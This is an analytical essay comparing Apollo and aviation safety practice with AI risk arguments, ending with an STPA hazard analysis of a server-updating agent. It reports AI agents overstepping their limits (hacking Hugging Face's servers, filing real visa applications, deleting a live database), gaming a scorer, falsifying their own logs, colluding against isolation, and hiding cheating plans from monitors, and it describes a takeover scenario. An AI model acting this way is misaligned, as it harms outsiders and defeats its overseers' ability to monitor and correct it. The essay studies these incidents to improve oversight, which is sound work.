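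The Apollo comparison also can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Some advocates argue that an AI built by people who can't align it will miss the good outcomes, just as a rocket launched by people who can't steer will miss a target as small as the Moon. The Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky, so a rocket fired at random would almost certainly miss. But AI developers don't work at random, because they keep the behaviour they like and train away what they don't. The two sides dispute whether a safe superintelligence is a tiny target, and the size of the Moon has no bearing on that. Tegmark's claim that safety work "ensured" Apollo's success is also too strong, since the reliabilities in NASA's 1965 contracts implied that more than one mission in four would fail.

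The comparison also does not show that anyone knows how to prevent the accidents on the list. Critics often compare early AI safety research to medieval Chinese scholars trying to make the Saturn V safe using what they knew about fire arrows. Defenders answer that the research is more like working out calculus and the law of gravity, which rocket engineers eventually needed. This is a fair defence of theory, but someone could master both subjects and still not know that nylon is dangerous in a cabin full of oxygen.

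The Apollo comparison supports a slowdown in AI development better than it supports a ban. When NASA stopped crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire, it knew what repairs it needed to make, and it kept testing rockets without crews. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence must also argue that nobody knows what changes would make a superintelligence safe.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has challenged people who want rules for AI to name one explicit change of behaviour, who would have to make it, and how it would make the world safer. He wrote that he had seen no explicit rule, only demands to "control it". By late 2026 Dario Amodei and others had named several, such as a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Explaining how such a rule would make the world safer is harder, because it requires some account of what people would learn during the wait.

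### Where the cases differ

The table compares the Moon landing and the lunar quarantine with advanced AI. The last column shows which side of the dispute each difference between the landing and AI favors.

| | Moon landing | Lunar quarantine | Advanced AI | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Good theories of motion and combustion | No knowledge of lunar life | No theory that predicts a model's behaviour | Both: it weakens forecasts of doom and assurances of safety |
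| Defined mission | Land a crew and bring it home | Keep any organism contained | Almost any task | Mostly advocates |
| Testable parts | Valves, engines, brackets | The laboratory, but not the germs | Present models, but not a superintelligence | Mostly critics |
| Who bears the risk | Three volunteers | Everyone, mostly unasked | Everyone, mostly unasked | Advocates |
| Accountable agency | NASA | NASA, with a committee it could block | Competing companies in several countries | Advocates of regulation; critics of stopping alone |
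| Deadline and rival | End of the 1960s; the Soviet Union | The same | No fixed date; many rivals | Advocates on haste; critics on the cost of losing |
| Reaction to being tested | None | None | Possible | Advocates |

Apollo's engineers could plan a trajectory years ahead because they understood the forces involved. Nobody can predict in the same way what a trained model will do in a situation its developers haven't tried. Advocates find this ignorance alarming, with good reason, but it also makes it hard to justify being 95 per cent sure that AI will kill everybody. Developers know little more about how their models work, so a promise from them that it won't is just as hard to justify.

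Apollo's contractors had to prove that a rocket stage was fit to fly, so nobody had to prove that it would explode in order to stop a launch. If AI companies had the same burden of proof, a poor understanding of a model would count against releasing it. A person can support giving them that burden and still think catastrophe is unlikely.

Past success can lead people to underestimate that burden. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* draws this lesson from the Challenger disaster. Each earlier shuttle flight that returned safely with eroded seals made the next one feel safer. An AI company would repeat the mistake if its agents escaped a sandbox without doing much harm and everyone then worried less about sandboxing.

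An essay in Communications of the ACM that criticizes the technology industry's talk of "moonshots" describes Apollo as a triumph of management as much as engineering. Because the launch date was fixed, managers could work backwards to determine when each of thousands of subsystems had to be ready for testing. Nobody can plan a superintelligence this way, because nobody can list its subsystems. Apollo may not even be a good model for spaceflight. An article in The New Atlantis criticizes American space policy as "in the grips of an ideology" that later programmes must copy Apollo.

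The lack of a specification weakens the claim that AI safety work is already engineering in NASA's sense. It weakens assurances of safety even more, because a company can't show that its machine meets a specification nobody has written, while people can recognise mass death as a failure without one.

The critics' strongest point against the comparison is the difference in testing. Apollo's contractors could shake a bracket until it broke, but no one can test the AI system that the catastrophe warnings describe, because it doesn't exist. Developers can, however, run a present model millions of times at little cost, which NASA could not do with its hardware. This is reasonable reassurance for people who expect problems to show up early. It is less reassuring if a model can tell a test from real use, which Apollo's hardware could not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the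 scoring of their own hacking tasks. That is cruder than behaving well until the test ends, but it already makes test results harder to trust.

In his TED talk, Tegmark says the passengers on the journey with AI "aren't just three astronauts but all of humanity". He means this to be inspiring, and it is also his best reason for holding AI to a stricter standard than Apollo. The astronauts had some idea of the risk and could have refused to go, but hardly anyone has agreed to the risk from AI. NASA's goal allowed each crew a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. For 8 billion people, the same risk comes to 8 million expected deaths.

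NASA could also halt its own programme, as it did after the fire, while no single company can halt AI. Advocates of a pause conclude that governments need the power to halt it. Opponents conclude that a careful company would only fall behind a careless one. This objection holds against one company stopping alone, but is weak against a rule that binds every company. Apollo was also a race, so rivalry is more a similarity than a difference. But David Sacks and others who fear China could fairly say that losing the race to the Moon would have hurt mostly America's prestige, and that losing the lead in AI might do the country much more harm.

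### The fire, read both ways

Advocates see the Apollo 1 fire as a reason for more caution. If a programme full of safety engineers missed a hazard as familiar as fire in pure oxygen, a young AI company in a hurry will probably miss less familiar ones.

Critics can also cite the same fire against the advocates. According to the review board, the Apollo team neglected ordinary dangers in favor of difficult ones, and people who focus on superintelligence may likewise overlook a badly secured sandbox. Ordinary restrictions of that kind failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

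The critics' reading is a fair criticism of advocates who neglect ordinary security, but it doesn't support doing less safety work, since NASA responded to the Apollo 1 fire by doing more.

The fire also weakens the simplest version of Tegmark's argument, which presents Apollo as a model for getting things right the first time. NASA made Apollo 11 safer partly by applying what it had learned from those deaths.

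### The quarantine as a closer match

The lunar quarantine would have been a better parallel for Tegmark. The feared harm threatened everyone, nobody had seen it happen, and the case for taking it seriously rested on an analogy with smallpox. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, recounts that life on other worlds had gone from science fiction to a serious scientific question within a few decades. People who warn of AI catastrophe would say much the same about superintelligence.

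The warning also took years to have any effect. According to Carter, NASA paid little attention when panels of the National Academy of Sciences warned of the danger in 1960 and 1962. It began to take notice in April 1963, after Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about Moon germs at a budget hearing. George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flights, later admitted to Congress that the agency should have seen the need for a laboratory in 1961 rather than 1964.

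*Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* presents the precautions largely as prudent, with officials spending millions because of "a completely abstract argument about alien germs". The House of Representatives passed the budget that included the laboratory by 349 votes to 10, and the landing still met its deadline. A timeline from the National Academies records that in January 1970 the committee overseeing the quarantine favoured releasing crews from it. A scientific board saw no reason to stop the quarantine that February, and it ended in 1971, after three crews had returned from the surface in good health.

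Precautions against AI are unlikely to end as neatly as the Apollo quarantine did. The Moon either had dangerous germs or it didn't, and rock and dust from a few missions persuaded nearly everyone that it didn't. Finding one AI model harmless gives people much less evidence about the stronger one its makers will build next.

Jordan Bimm, a historian of science, calls the quarantine "planetary protection security theatre" in Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*. The scientists who met in 1964 thought a quarantine was necessary but expected it, at best, to slow an organism's escape. In 1965 a NASA official wrote that the agency had a moral obligation to prevent contamination even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule, but in 1969 NASA let the crew open the hatch at sea.

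The paperwork Carter describes helps explain the change. In August 1967 the health and farming agencies agreed not to interfere with the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA had a seat on the committee, so it could veto its own regulators. In April 1969 the chairman, David Sencer, protested that the recovery plan "violates the concept of containment", but then accepted it. Nobody inspected the laboratory to check that NASA had made the changes the committee wanted. Officials signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before splashdown.

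This should be the most useful part of Apollo's record for anyone designing outside oversight of AI companies. Amodei's plan would give evaluators employee-level access so that they could see and report problems, but Sencer's committee could do both and still couldn't keep the hatch shut.

Christopher Kraft, the best-known of NASA's flight controllers, had the opposite complaint. He blamed "a few scientists crying wolf" for a programme he called "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". Bimm objects that NASA only pretended to guard against the danger, whereas Kraft objected that NASA had to pretend a danger existed. Critics make both complaints about companies' AI safety work. A critic who calls that work theatre should say which complaint they mean, because the first implies that companies need stronger precautions and the second that they need none.

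Kraft was right that the Moon had no dangerous germs, but that is weak evidence that his judgement was better than Carl Sagan's. Someone who thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of such germs would also have expected to find none.

The odds given to Congress allow a rough check on NASA's decision to open the hatch. In March 1966 Mueller put the chance of bringing back deadly material at "one in a hundred million", and in another hearing that year he said one in a billion. If the material would have killed all of the world's 3.4 billion or so people, the first figure comes to 34 expected deaths and the second to 3.4. If lifting the sealed capsule onto the ship had carried a 10 per cent chance of killing the three astronauts, that would have added 0.3 expected deaths. Keeping the capsule sealed would then have been worth the danger if it cut the chance of a lethal escape by about 1 per cent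 on the first figure, or about 9 per cent on the second.

So NASA could justify opening the hatch only if it thought the rest of the quarantine was too leaky for a sealed capsule to help much, or if it didn't believe its own odds. The second explanation seems likely. Carter gives no reason for the tenfold change between hearings, and Mueller may have been looking for a number to express "very unlikely". That is also a reason not to put much weight on the calculation.

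Dagomar Degroot told the reporter that people tend to focus on likelier, smaller dangers and play down unlikely, enormous ones, and that they do this with AI too. *The Precipice* (2020), Bayesian Investor's review of Toby Ord's book on existential risk, reports that Ord also cites the leaky quarantine as evidence that experts are careless about tiny risks of catastrophe. The quarantine is a good example of such carelessness, but a few examples can't show how common it is, especially when the people who collect them are looking for it.

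The laboratory's tests had another weakness. In February 1967 the committee decided that the tests should look for harm to living things and need not detect every sign of life. A reader of *Defending against hypothetical moon life* pointed out that a lunar organism might have left every shrimp in the tanks healthy and still taken over the oceans by growing slightly more efficiently than Earth's plants. The author replied that somebody might have noticed the water changing colour, though perhaps too late. AI evaluators have the same difficulty, since they can test only for the kinds of harm they have thought of.

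The same question has come up again with plans to bring rocks back from Mars. *Black swans from MARS?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) reports that NASA officials thought the rocks were unlikely to be dangerous, but that the agency had to prepare anyway because one purpose of collecting them was to look for life. EarthSky describes a proposal to examine such samples on the Moon first. A laboratory there might leak as badly as the one in Houston, but it would be far from anyone the leak could infect.

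### A claim that fits the record

Tegmark's argument would fit Apollo better if it started from the risk of lunar germs instead of the fuel tanks. The argument might then be that people who build something that could harm everyone, even if it probably won't, should work out beforehand how that could happen, and that someone who loses nothing by a delay should decide whether their precautions are good enough. Steven Pinker, who wants independent oversight of AI, could probably accept that, though Kraft would not have.

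The weak point of this claim is the word "could". Without some threshold, the claim would also require a committee for Pinker's killer gerbils. Moon germs met the threshold on the basis of a historical analogy and a senator's question. The case for taking AI risk seriously is stronger because researchers can study misbehaviour in existing systems, although none of it has come close to killing everyone.

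The claim also does not establish how long any delay should be. The quarantine isolated the astronauts for three weeks and did not postpone the landing. Advocates of delaying AI for years are asking for much more, and have to show what people would gain from the extra time.

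## Whether AI can be made safe by learning from failures

Extra time would be most useful if people could spend it learning from the failures of the AI they already have. Yann LeCun thinks AI will become safe this way, as every technology does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the method can't work for a superintelligence, because its first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

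### Jet engines and space probes

LeCun usually argues by analogy with aircraft. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he imagines someone in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without testing it first, and hoping it doesn't blow up. He thinks Yudkowsky pictures superintelligence arriving this way, whereas real engineers would spend decades testing and refining it, as they did with airliners. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him calling this "iterative refinement". He admits there that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes have, but says they "will not wipe out humanity".

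TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Refinement worked because investigators learned from those deaths and later passengers benefited. It may well work again if no mistake with AI can kill everyone. The argument depends on that claim, but the history of jets can't support it, because no jet could ever have killed everyone.

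LeCun explained his confidence in a 2016 Facebook post, which he marked as not entirely serious. He wrote that a robot takeover would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). Many accidents, including the Apollo 1 fire, have needed a conjunction of mistakes, so his argument is less reassuring than it sounds.

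Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't call back for repairs. Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives Mars Observer as one of two examples from NASA. The $813 million probe had flown for 330 days when NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked into its pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes, an excellent grasp of the physics and a vacuum chamber for testing equipment, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of leaking in zero gravity.

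His other example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they made it able to receive new software by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. Yudkowsky argues that a mistake can destroy the means of correcting mistakes. A company that plans to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI likewise depends on the AI not having interfered with either process.

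But Viking 1 is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for six years, so people do sometimes succeed at the first try. His explanation is that good engineers attempt only projects that should work according to science they understand well. He writes that NASA's engineers would refuse a request for a contagious virus that stops ageing, and he thinks people understand ageing much better than what goes on inside a language model. His argument therefore needs both premises, that people get only one try and that they don't understand what they are building.

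### What weaker systems can teach

The obvious objection is that developers can build weaker systems, watch them fail and correct the faults before they build stronger ones, rather than going straight to a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky answers that people can run such experiments safely only on an AI that can't kill everyone, but the lessons have to hold for one that can. He argues that lending someone ten dollars won't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he may see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. He also cites the Maginot Line, the forts that France built after the First World War, to argue that an army with long experience of fighting Germans still had only one try at the next war. The French army applied what it had learned from many battles that hadn't lost it the country. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected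 to have days to respond, and France fell.

Several researchers who disagree with him accept much of this. One commenter on the essay summarizes their position as accepting that there is a first critical try, but holding that people can learn from experiments before it. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is about how much of that learning carries over, and that the essay doesn't settle this. A commenter on *The rocket alignment problem part 2* makes a similar point about cost. If deploying a powerful AI safely is as hard as flying a rocket correctly the first time with twice the thrust of any rocket tested before, and skipping the intermediate tests adds 10 per cent to the cost, then the commenter considers the problem real but manageable.

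The dispute can be framed as a question of how many dangerous faults weaker systems reveal. Suppose they reveal 99 out of every 100 faults that could make a superintelligence lethal, and developers fix them. That rate would be excellent for an airliner, because the last fault would destroy one aircraft and investigators would then find it, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the last fault is enough to kill everyone. His analogies show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how often they do, and LeCun has no measurement of this either.

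A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The most hopeful possibility is a series of failures, like those in aviation, that are bad enough to teach people something but mild enough to survive.

### How flying became safe

LeCun is right that air travel has become safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 how many passengers boarded commercial flights worldwide for each one killed in an accident or attack.

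| Period | Boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, which means that it halved roughly every nine years.

Accident investigation helped make flying safer. The world's first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, made dozens of modifications and resumed flying before anyone knew the cause. In April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea. They also put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate the pressure changes of thousands of flights. The metal cracked near the corner of a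 window. De Havilland had tested for this weakness before the Comet entered service, but on a piece of fuselage that earlier tests had accidentally strengthened.

A redesigned Comet made the first transatlantic passenger flights by jet in October 1958, so the jet in LeCun's example existed two years before the date he gave. Its makers did test it, but it was safe partly because of what they had learned from 56 deaths.

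Before an airliner can be certified to carry passengers, its manufacturer must also show regulators that the design meets detailed standards. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean a probability of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers have to work out this probability from tests and analysis, because nobody could establish it by waiting for crashes. Aviation is therefore partly an example of the foresight that Max Tegmark recommends.

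Pilots also report accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake and told their company, but the warning hadn't reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for such reports.

Even in aviation, lessons don't always lead to action. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that helicopters and airliners had already come too close there more than 15,000 times since 2021. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that a year and a half after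 the collision, the NTSB was still urging the House and the Senate to agree on a safety bill.

The improvement also depended on the industry surviving its crashes. Suppose that one flight in a million crashed, roughly a third of the risk in the 1970s, and that the first crash put an end to aviation for good. The chance of getting through a million flights would be

0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Airlines now make more than 30 million flights a year. Under that rule, aviation would have ended long before anyone could learn the lessons that made it safe.

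Aviation could learn from failures because society could survive each crash, people knew it had happened, investigators could usually find out why, and somebody could then force airlines and manufacturers to change what they did.

AI companies have sometimes learned from failures on a small scale. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. After he complained publicly, Replit's chief executive apologised and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones.

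### The failures of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, were being tested on hacking with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

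METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts said they were stealing the answers, but they already had a way to produce those. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

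The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained some private data and, the following week, gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data and called the incident a "warning shot".

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said afterwards that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests. Two months before the attack, METR had described 44 incidents in which agents from the leading companies acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had broken out of test environments, and some had faked results.

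In October Anthropic disclosed several more incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

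OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In September one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

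OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to attack its defences and repairing the flaws they found. By then it was also reviewing its models' past activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### How AI compares with aviation

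Society survived all of these failures easily, so the first condition held in 2026. This is the best argument for LeCun's approach, since companies can now study real misbehaviour that killed no one. Yudkowsky expects this condition to fail eventually, but only once, so years of survivable incidents wouldn't prove him wrong.

The failures were much harder to see than a plane crash. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later it discovered that its agents were responsible. One of its teams had noticed early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't grasp what those signs meant. Anthropic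 took about two months to notice the false police tip, and Hoefer reports that the police complained about the delay.

Plane crash investigators can also rely on a flight recorder, which has no reason to mislead them. But the July agents did extensive research into falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These were all small trials and easy to spot. METR saw no sign of larger falsification but couldn't rule it out. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

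Correcting a fault in an AI model can make it harder to see the next time, because a model, unlike an aircraft wing, can learn to conceal its faults. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it often went on cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

OpenAI found it plausible that the agents misbehaved because they tended to seek high scores by unintended means, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and readily adopted one another's goals. About 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 22 per cent that none of OpenAI's models had solved. The company also found that some of the misbehaviour had become more common during an earlier training run, and says that training "may have contributed" to the agents' tendency to repeat it.

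That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the Comet's investigators went further and made a fuselage fail in the same way. METR had wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack. They could not run the main model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it, and their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Comet also shows the danger of starting again too early. OpenAI changed its safeguards after July, but another model got out in September, although through a different weakness.

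Enforced change is the condition that aviation met best and AI meets worst. OpenAI made substantial changes, including a rule that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI chose these measures itself, and Platformer points out that no law required the company to publish as much about the attack as it did. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that when editing the report it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions. In October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired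 those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they hadn't verified the repairs.

The American government has started to build a system closer to aviation's. In October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance also covers near-misses and gives companies a way to report them. A White House task force went further and said developers must disclose incidents immediately.

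Two bills would create an investigative board. The bill Representatives Luttrell and Torres introduced in November would place the board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, with no power to regulate or assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create an independent board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that people could report near-misses to this board anonymously. The companies now largely investigate themselves, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

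The lack of power to punish isn't a serious flaw in either bill, because the NTSB can't punish anyone either. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what went wrong can also help people sue the company, which gives engineers a reason to be less candid. Aviation deals with this partly through a law that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. But the NTSB works alongside the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft, while neither bill would create a body that could stop a training run.

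### Weak security or early loss of control

On one reading of the July attack, the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI's security was too weak to confine them to it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's later experiments somewhat support this reading. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this result is less impressive because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

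On the other reading, this was an early case of the loss of control that advocates had predicted. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes this view in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. Such a group might weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models as they arrive and gradually take over AI development. By then governments and armies might depend on the systems it controlled.

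The agents' own reasoning counts against the milder reading that they were only trying to pass the test. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security.

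But the agents weren't much like the unified opponent in takeover stories either. They got in one another's way, and some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. They were trying to fool a scoring program, not the people at OpenAI, and Cotra accepts that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Her 50 per cent is also hard to use, because nobody can say when AI is halfway to a takeover without knowing how far away a takeover is. More usefully, she argues that agents able to do all this could have tried to deceive people instead, and that the next group might not give such a clear warning.

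The two readings are largely compatible, since advocates never assumed that a system must have an unusual goal or defeat strong security to be dangerous. The remaining disagreement is over whether better security and training will keep up with more capable agents.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, five months before the attack. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It concludes that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also warns that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

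The July attack doesn't meet that report's definition, because OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. The attack does fit the American guidance on control incidents, but Hoefer suggests that 20 unprocessed visa applications do too. People who say that AI companies have "lost control" may therefore mean anything from an AI agent mishandling forms to the end of human government.

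### From misbehaviour to extinction

The incidents showed that capable agents can break rules they understand, cooperate when their makers meant to keep them apart, and harm outsiders before anyone notices. These were open questions in 2025, and critics can no longer dismiss such behaviour as science fiction. The incidents occurred at a leading company whose staff had strong reasons to prevent them.

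Extinction would require much more. The agents would have to escape people trying to stop them, keep themselves running without those people's help, and kill or permanently disempower billions of others. The July attack did not test most of these steps. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and much of their activity subsided when their runs ended.

How much the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk of extinction depends on how likely they think such an attack would have been if AI were never going to cause it. A sceptic who already expected careless companies to have accidents has little reason to change their estimate. Someone who thinks the attack was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't should raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, or one of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

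It would be much stronger evidence if agents hid from a company's staff rather than from a scoring program, or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid being switched off. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the July agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. The best way to find out would be to run the main model again under much tighter security, but when METR asked, even OpenAI's researchers had no access to it.

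## Whether work on AI catastrophe meets the standards of safety engineering

Max Tegmark claims that people who think through AI catastrophe are doing safety engineering. One way to test this claim is to compare their work with what engineers expect of one another. For example, engineers who investigate a failure normally expect to be able to run the failed system again. If Tegmark is right, people who think through AI catastrophe should be able to go through the steps of safety engineering and say where they get stuck.

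### The steps of a hazard analysis

Industries differ in the details, but the work usually goes something like this:

1. Define the system, its purpose and the conditions in which people will use it.
2. List the losses nobody will accept and the hazards that could lead to them.
3. Trace how each hazard could come about.
4. Turn those causes into requirements that a designer can meet.
5. Verify, by test or analysis, that the system meets them.
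6. Give someone the authority to refuse to let it operate.

A rule that a lift must hold twice its rated load cannot be applied until someone has decided what the rated load is.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a version of these steps that several groups of researchers have applied to AI since 2024. Older methods such as FMEA look for parts that break. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also looks for accidents in which nothing breaks, because, as she explains in the *STPA Handbook*, working parts can still interact in unsafe ways. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, give the example of a spacecraft whose software wrongly registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Investigators think NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. A sensor probably picked up the jolt of the legs unfolding, and the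 software treated the jolt as a touchdown, as its rules required.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four stages: defining the losses and hazards, diagramming who controls what, identifying commands that could be unsafe, and working out why a controller might give them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. A command can be unsafe because it isn't given when needed, causes harm when given, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain that a precise description of an unsafe command names the controller, the command, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard.

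According to a 2024 presentation from AVIATE, a research centre at the University of Illinois, engineers can also use the method before a detailed design exists. That partly answers Yann LeCun's objection that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. An analyst can identify the commands that must not go wrong before anyone has chosen the parts, although verifying the result still requires a machine to test.

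### An agent with access to a company's servers

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to install security updates on its 200 servers. This is plausible. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can give agents access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

The company first defines the job. The agent works at night, with one engineer on call. It may install updates and restart servers, but it has no reason to open the customer database or contact computers outside the company.

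The company won't accept losing its customers' data, cutting off their service for more than an hour, or damaging anyone else's computers. Several hazards could lead to those losses: the agent has access its task doesn't need, a server restarts without a usable backup, the agent keeps working after the engineer should have stopped it, or the agent's log is false. The table gives one unsafe command for each hazard.

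| Command | How it becomes unsafe | A way it could happen | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer grants access | Grants more than the task needs | An update fails for lack of permission, and a tired engineer grants full rights | Extra rights expire within an hour and never cover the customer database | Try to open the database with the agent's password |
| Agent restarts a server | Too early | The backup program reports "started", and the agent takes this to mean "finished" | A server refuses to restart until a separate program has checked its backup | Interrupt a backup and order a restart |
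| Engineer stops the agent | Too late | The alert arrives while the engineer is asleep | The agent loses its access if nobody answers an alert within a minute | Send an alert at 3 a.m. and ignore it |
| Monitor raises an alert | Doesn't raise it when needed | The agent edits the log that the monitor reads | The log sits where the agent can't write to it | Try to change the log with the agent's password |

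In the second row, every part works as designed, so a list of broken parts would probably miss the danger.

The third row needs more work. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors of timing and duration could be particularly hard to deal with because AI can act much faster than the people in charge of it. If cutting off an agent's access takes a minute, an agent that issues five commands a second can issue 300 in that time. OpenAI can cut off its research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家, but the agent could still issue 175 commands before then. The company therefore also needs to require the agent to wait for approval before any irreversible command, such as wiping a disk.

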